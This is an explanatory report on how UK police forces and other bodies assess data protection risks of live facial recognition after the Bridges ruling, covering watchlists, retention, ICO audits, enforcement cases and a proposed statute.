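A measure has to change what someone does. South Wales Police promised in its operating procedure that watchlists would be "both proportionate and necessary". This repeats the legal test but doesn't tell an officer whom to leave off.

Retention periods are measures too, and they need exact wording. South Wales Police deleted passers-by's templates at once but kept the ordinary camera footage for 31 days, and someone could make new templates from it. An assessment that said the force deleted passers-by's data at once would therefore be wrong about the footage. A false alert could also leave a report naming someone on the watchlist who was not at the scene. The force could reduce both risks by limiting who may see the footage and by marking or deleting false reports.

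One safeguard can also interfere with another. South Wales Police deleted unmatched faces to protect passers-by, but this removed the data it needed to check its deployments for bias. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police have since had the National Physical Laboratory test their software for differences in accuracy by race, age and sex, which doesn't require keeping the faces of all passers-by.

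### Consultation, sign-off and review

The author next decides whether the remaining risk is high. If it is, the force must consult the ICO and wait for its answer. In one example in its guidance, the ICO writes that a force in this position "should consider" consulting, but the guidance's main text and section 65 make consultation compulsory. The wait can delay a deployment. If South Wales Police had consulted on 11 October 2018, the date of its assessment, and the ICO had taken the full six weeks and the extra month, the answer might not have come until 22 December. That would have been a day too late to use the technology on Queen Street on 21 December, the anniversary of its deployment there.

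This gives forces a reason to play down the remaining risk. The Metropolitan Police concluded in its early assessment that the remaining risk was not high because its policy documents and the assessment itself had reduced it. That may have been right, but anyone writing an assessment should name the specific rule that reduces each risk. In 2018, South Wales Police had no limit on adding people to watchlists for intelligence purposes, so it would have struggled to call the remaining risk low.

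Section 64 does not require a signature, but the Metropolitan Police and British Transport Police both require approval from the data protection officer, who advises the force on data protection and monitors its compliance. Whoever signs should first see the final operating rules. A senior official at Immigration Enforcement signed off the Home Office's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Template* (2025) on 1 September 2025, after data protection staff and lawyers had reviewed drafts. But the first version of the operating procedure, which has separate chapters on who can be put on a watchlist and where the technology can be used, is dated 22 October (Home Office (2025)). Unless the official had seen a draft, they signed without seeing these rules.

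A force should review the assessment whenever the watchlist categories, locations, software or law change. Surrey Police and Sussex Police left missing people off their first watchlists and promised to update their documents if that changed. A court ruling can also make a review necessary. The Metropolitan Police's early text relied on the 2019 judgment, which the Court of Appeal overturned in August 2020.

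### Councils, schools and other bodies outside law enforcement

A body that is not processing data for law enforcement is covered by the UK GDPR, the general data protection law, and must carry out assessments under Article 35. A council may have to follow both regimes, because Part 3 of the 2018 Act also applies to bodies that use statutory powers to investigate or prosecute crime. Even the Metropolitan Police mixed up the two regimes in the introduction to its early assessment, citing Article 35 and section 57, which is about designing systems to protect data, when its duty came from section 64.

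Most of the steps stay the same. Article 35 also requires an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms, so a court would probably apply the reasoning in *Bridges* to it. The finding about passers-by should carry over as well, since Haddon-Cave and Swift relied partly on the history of nearly identical words in the GDPR. But there are differences:

- Article 35 expressly requires an assessment for large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place.
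- The assessment must itself cover necessity and proportionality, so a weak analysis of either is a defect in the document.
- The body must take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and seek the views of the people affected where appropriate.
- If a high risk remains, Article 36 gives the regulator eight weeks to respond, and up to six more for complex cases.

The legal basis changes most when a council or school, rather than the police, uses live facial recognition. The council or school needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the UK GDPR and a separate condition under Article 9 for using biometric data to identify people. It cannot rely on the police's common law powers.

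In England and Wales, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 also requires schools to get written consent from a parent before using a child's face data in an automated recognition system, and to stop if the child objects. This affects where a school can put a camera. If it uses facial recognition to take payment for lunch, a camera covering the whole queue would scan children who have not agreed, whereas one at the till could scan only those who choose to face it.

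## How assessments have been checked since the ruling

Nobody outside a police force has to review its impact assessment before it uses facial recognition, unless the force decides that a high risk remains and consults the ICO. Most checks therefore happen afterwards, if they happen at all.

| Check | What it relies on | What can come of it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO audit | Policies, selected records, staff interviews and demonstrations | Recommendations and a public summary | Anything outside the audit's scope or introduced later |
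| ICO enforcement | Evidence of a suspected breach | A reprimand, a binding notice or a fine | Breaches that nobody reports |
| Judicial review | Evidence and argument from the parties | A ruling that binds the force | Faults that the claimant does not plead |
| Researchers and journalists | The published assessment | Criticism, a complaint or a legal challenge | What officers do in practice |

The ICO can impose an audit under section 146 of the Data Protection Act 2018, or agree one with the force under section 129. Outsiders can examine an assessment only if the force releases it, voluntarily or in response to a freedom of information request, because section 64 does not require publication. A court can settle a legal question with more authority than anyone else, but it is slow. Bridges won 22 months after he filed his claim, when the assessment he was challenging was almost two years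 old.

### The ICO's audits of police facial recognition

The ICO's November 2026 audit of the Metropolitan Police led to 29 recommendations, three of them urgent. All three urgent ones concerned retrospective searches, in which officers compare an image they already hold, such as a CCTV still, with a database of stored photographs. The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) defines urgent recommendations as those addressing "clear and immediate risks" to a body's ability to comply with data protection law. The Met's most pressing problems therefore seem to lie outside the kind of live system that *Bridges* was about. That is mildly reassuring about its live cameras, but it doesn't show that the impact assessment for them is adequate.

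Three months earlier, the ICO had published *Facial recognition in law enforcement*, a report on its audits of five forces. Compliance in these audits was also higher for live than for retrospective use, according to Muncaster (2026) in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reported that the ICO made 107 recommendations and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. But Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the ICO, said that forces still needed to make "significant improvements" and urged every force in England and Wales to use the findings.

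Neither article lists impact assessments among the areas for improvement, but some of the weaknesses they list would undermine an assessment. The ICO wanted forces to keep clearer records of what personal data they use, where the data come from and who receives them. A force that doesn't know these things cannot describe its processing accurately, as section 64(3)(a) requires. The ICO also wanted forces to check that their systems are accurate and to reduce the risk of bias. A force that has not done so can only guess how often its software will pick out the wrong person, or whether it will misidentify some groups more often than others.

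The second problem can affect many forces at once. In December 2025, a Home Office report showed that software the police used for retrospective searches was, in some circumstances, more likely to return wrong results for some demographic groups. Any force that had relied on the software being unbiased would have needed to reopen its assessment.

Essex Police found possible accuracy and bias problems in its live system and paused deployments before the ICO's auditors arrived, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The force had deployed the system 77 times, most recently on 26 August 2025, and the audit followed in November. In tests of the Corsight software reported in Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*, the false positive rate was one in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000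 images and one in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800. An assessment that used the error rate for the shorter list would underestimate false alerts by a factor of ten if the force deployed the longer one.

The same tests show why an assessment that reports a difference as "not significant" should also give the sample size. The software recognised 94% of the Black men it should have recognised and 86% of the white men. The testers found no statistically significant effect of ethnicity or gender, but a test can miss a real difference if it includes too few people.

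The ICO audited South Wales Police and neighbouring Gwent Police together in 2025, with both forces' agreement. It gave live and retrospective use of facial recognition its top assurance rating, "high", although only South Wales Police was using the live form. The auditors reported that South Wales Police had a procedure for impact assessments, consulted the appropriate people inside and outside the force before completing them, and gave its data protection officer responsibility for oversight. The ICO (2025) also approved of the formal application, covering necessity and proportionality, that officers must make before each live deployment.

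This is a marked change from *Bridges*, where the ICO criticised the force's assessment, and approval from the same regulator is some evidence of improvement. But the ICO's published comments on the assessments concern how the force produces them. They do not show whether the current assessment deals with the risks of a loosely drawn watchlist, which the 2018 version failed to do. A force could consult widely and obtain every signature but still overlook those risks.

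Computer Weekly complained that the published summary lacked detail. The ICO made six recommendations on live use, one of them high priority, but did not say which one. It said the force needed to review its policies at suitable intervals and to record retention periods accurately and consistently across its main documents. If retention periods are inconsistent, an assessment might give a deletion date that officers working from another document do not follow.

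The ICO called the audit "a snapshot in time" that did not give other forces a green light, and warned that the ratings might not amount to a comprehensive assessment of compliance. It tailors each audit to the force and advises against comparing reports. South Wales and Gwent received 17 recommendations between them and the Metropolitan Police 29, but those totals are a poor guide to which force complies better.

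A force can also adopt a new use of facial recognition soon after the auditors leave. During the South Wales audit, the ICO observed a pilot of operator-initiated facial recognition, in which an officer uses a handheld device to scan the face of someone in the street. It offered feedback but no formal recommendations because the pilot was so new. By 20 November 2026, 100 Metropolitan Police officers were trialling the technology in London, and Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, objected that it allowed intrusive scans without people's consent. Officers with handheld devices choose whom to scan, so an assessment written for a van-mounted camera that scans everyone who passes would not be enough. The assessment would also have to consider how officers make that choice and whether they single out some groups.

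### Missing and thin assessments

The Metropolitan Police had no impact assessment when its officers began using Auror, a platform on which shops share footage and reports of shoplifting. Auror also matches images to link incidents and people. Officers and staff used it without the force's approval from March 2023 to September 2024, through about 500 accounts, 375 of them active. Between January and September 2024 they uploaded names, dates of birth, home addresses and other details relating to 179 people, three of them under 18. In October 2026 the ICO issued a reprimand and an enforcement notice. One of its four findings was that the force had not completed an impact assessment before starting high-risk processing (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*).

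The failure came to light after two internal incident reports drew attention to the platform. One concerned an officer who had uploaded the full names of suspects recognised in a shop's CCTV images. *Free to use, never approved* (Heaton, 2026), a technology adviser's blog post, reports that the ICO learned of it only when the force's data protection officer mentioned it during a conversation about something else. Heaton adds that the force had relied on training and policy reminders to keep staff off unapproved platforms, and had not tested whether they worked.

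The force reintroduced Auror in January 2026 with an assessment and a contract in place. The ICO still took action, and found that the force was still failing to ensure that staff used only approved platforms. A late assessment can make future use safer, but it does not undo the earlier breach. To find a system in use without an assessment, an auditor would have had to list the systems that officers actually log in to and check each one, because reading the force's existing assessments would not have revealed the gap.

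A Home Office trial of GPS tags for migrants is closer to *Bridges* because the complaint was about the quality of the analysis. In March 2024 the ICO (2024) issued an enforcement notice and a warning to the department for not sufficiently assessing the privacy risks of electronically monitoring people who had arrived in the UK by unauthorised means. The campaign group Privacy International had raised concerns about the trial with the ICO. According to its *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging*, the department had not properly considered how intrusive location tracking is or the specific risks to vulnerable people.

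In the tagging case, the ICO acted without waiting for a court to rule on the right to private life. The judges in *Bridges* relied on their finding on Article 8 to identify the faults in the assessment, but the tagging case shows that a regulator can start with the missing analysis instead. A public body that is confident of winning a human rights argument therefore still has good reason to examine the risks in detail.

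The Metropolitan Police carried out an assessment for its pilot of Foundry, a data platform made by the US company Palantir. In *Met Palantir pilot*, the journalist Adshead (2026) identified gaps in the assessment concerning surveillance, transparency and consultation with staff. These are criticisms, not findings of a breach, and whether the force had to consult staff depends on which law applies. Section 64 does not expressly require a force to consult the people affected. Article 35 of the UK GDPR does, where appropriate, and it would apply if the force were processing its employees' data to manage them rather than to investigate crime. An outsider could raise these points because the assessment was available to read, whereas for Auror there was no assessment to request.

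### Later case law

The courts have said little about such assessments since 2020. Panopticon's *AI and Policing* notes that more than five years passed after *Bridges* before a court again discussed the use of AI in public decision-making. The next case was Thompson and Carlo's challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy. It did not depend on section 64, so Holgate and Farbey did not have to decide whether the force's impact assessment was adequate. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that the challenge's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

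A court has now upheld the Metropolitan Police's rules on facial recognition. Unless the planned appeal succeeds, a claimant would struggle to show that the force's assessment wrongly assumes its rules are good enough, as South Wales Police's 2018 assessment did. The claimant would instead have to identify a risk that the force had failed to assess, such as the effect of a false match on the person officers stop.

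Claimants may also have little reason to bring such a case on its own. A force that lost only on section 64 could probably rewrite its assessment and carry on using facial recognition. A challenge to the rules offers more, because winning can force the police to change whom they look for and where.

### What a national statute would change

In November 2026 the Home Office set out a plan for a new oversight body and a statute on police facial recognition. Muncaster noted that rights groups had periodically called for stronger legislative safeguards before the police use the technology widely.

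A statute could fill the gap that made the 2018 assessment deficient. If Parliament specified whom officers may put on a watchlist and where they may use the cameras, an assessment could rely on the Act and focus on how the force would apply it. The force would also be in a stronger legal position than one relying on its own policy. Under the Human Rights Act, a court can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention but cannot strike it down, and a public body does not act unlawfully if it could not have acted differently under the Act.

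The effect of an Act would depend largely on its wording. One that let the police list anyone who posed a "risk of harm", and scan any "crime hotspot", would leave officers with most of their current discretion. Each force would then need narrower rules of its own, and its assessment would have to consider what could go wrong under them. A statute is also not the only possible remedy, since Holgate and Farbey upheld the London policy without one.

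National rules would not excuse each force from writing its own assessment either, unless Parliament added an exemption to section 64. The UK GDPR has one, which generally applies when a general impact assessment required by law has already covered the processing. The European Union's much stricter AI Act prohibits most live facial recognition by police in public places, but a force that relies on one of the exceptions must still normally complete a fundamental rights impact assessment first.

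For the Queen Street deployment, for example, an Act could have settled whether the 382 people wanted on warrants belonged on a watchlist. South Wales Police would still have had to estimate how many shoppers would pass the van and how often the software would wrongly flag one of them at the chosen threshold. The force would also have had to find out whether officers had already tried the addresses on file, and decide who could open the footage afterwards.

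The new oversight body could check those local answers, particularly if forces had to submit their assessments before deploying the cameras. Requiring this would also let the body identify a force that underestimates the remaining risk and so never consults the ICO.
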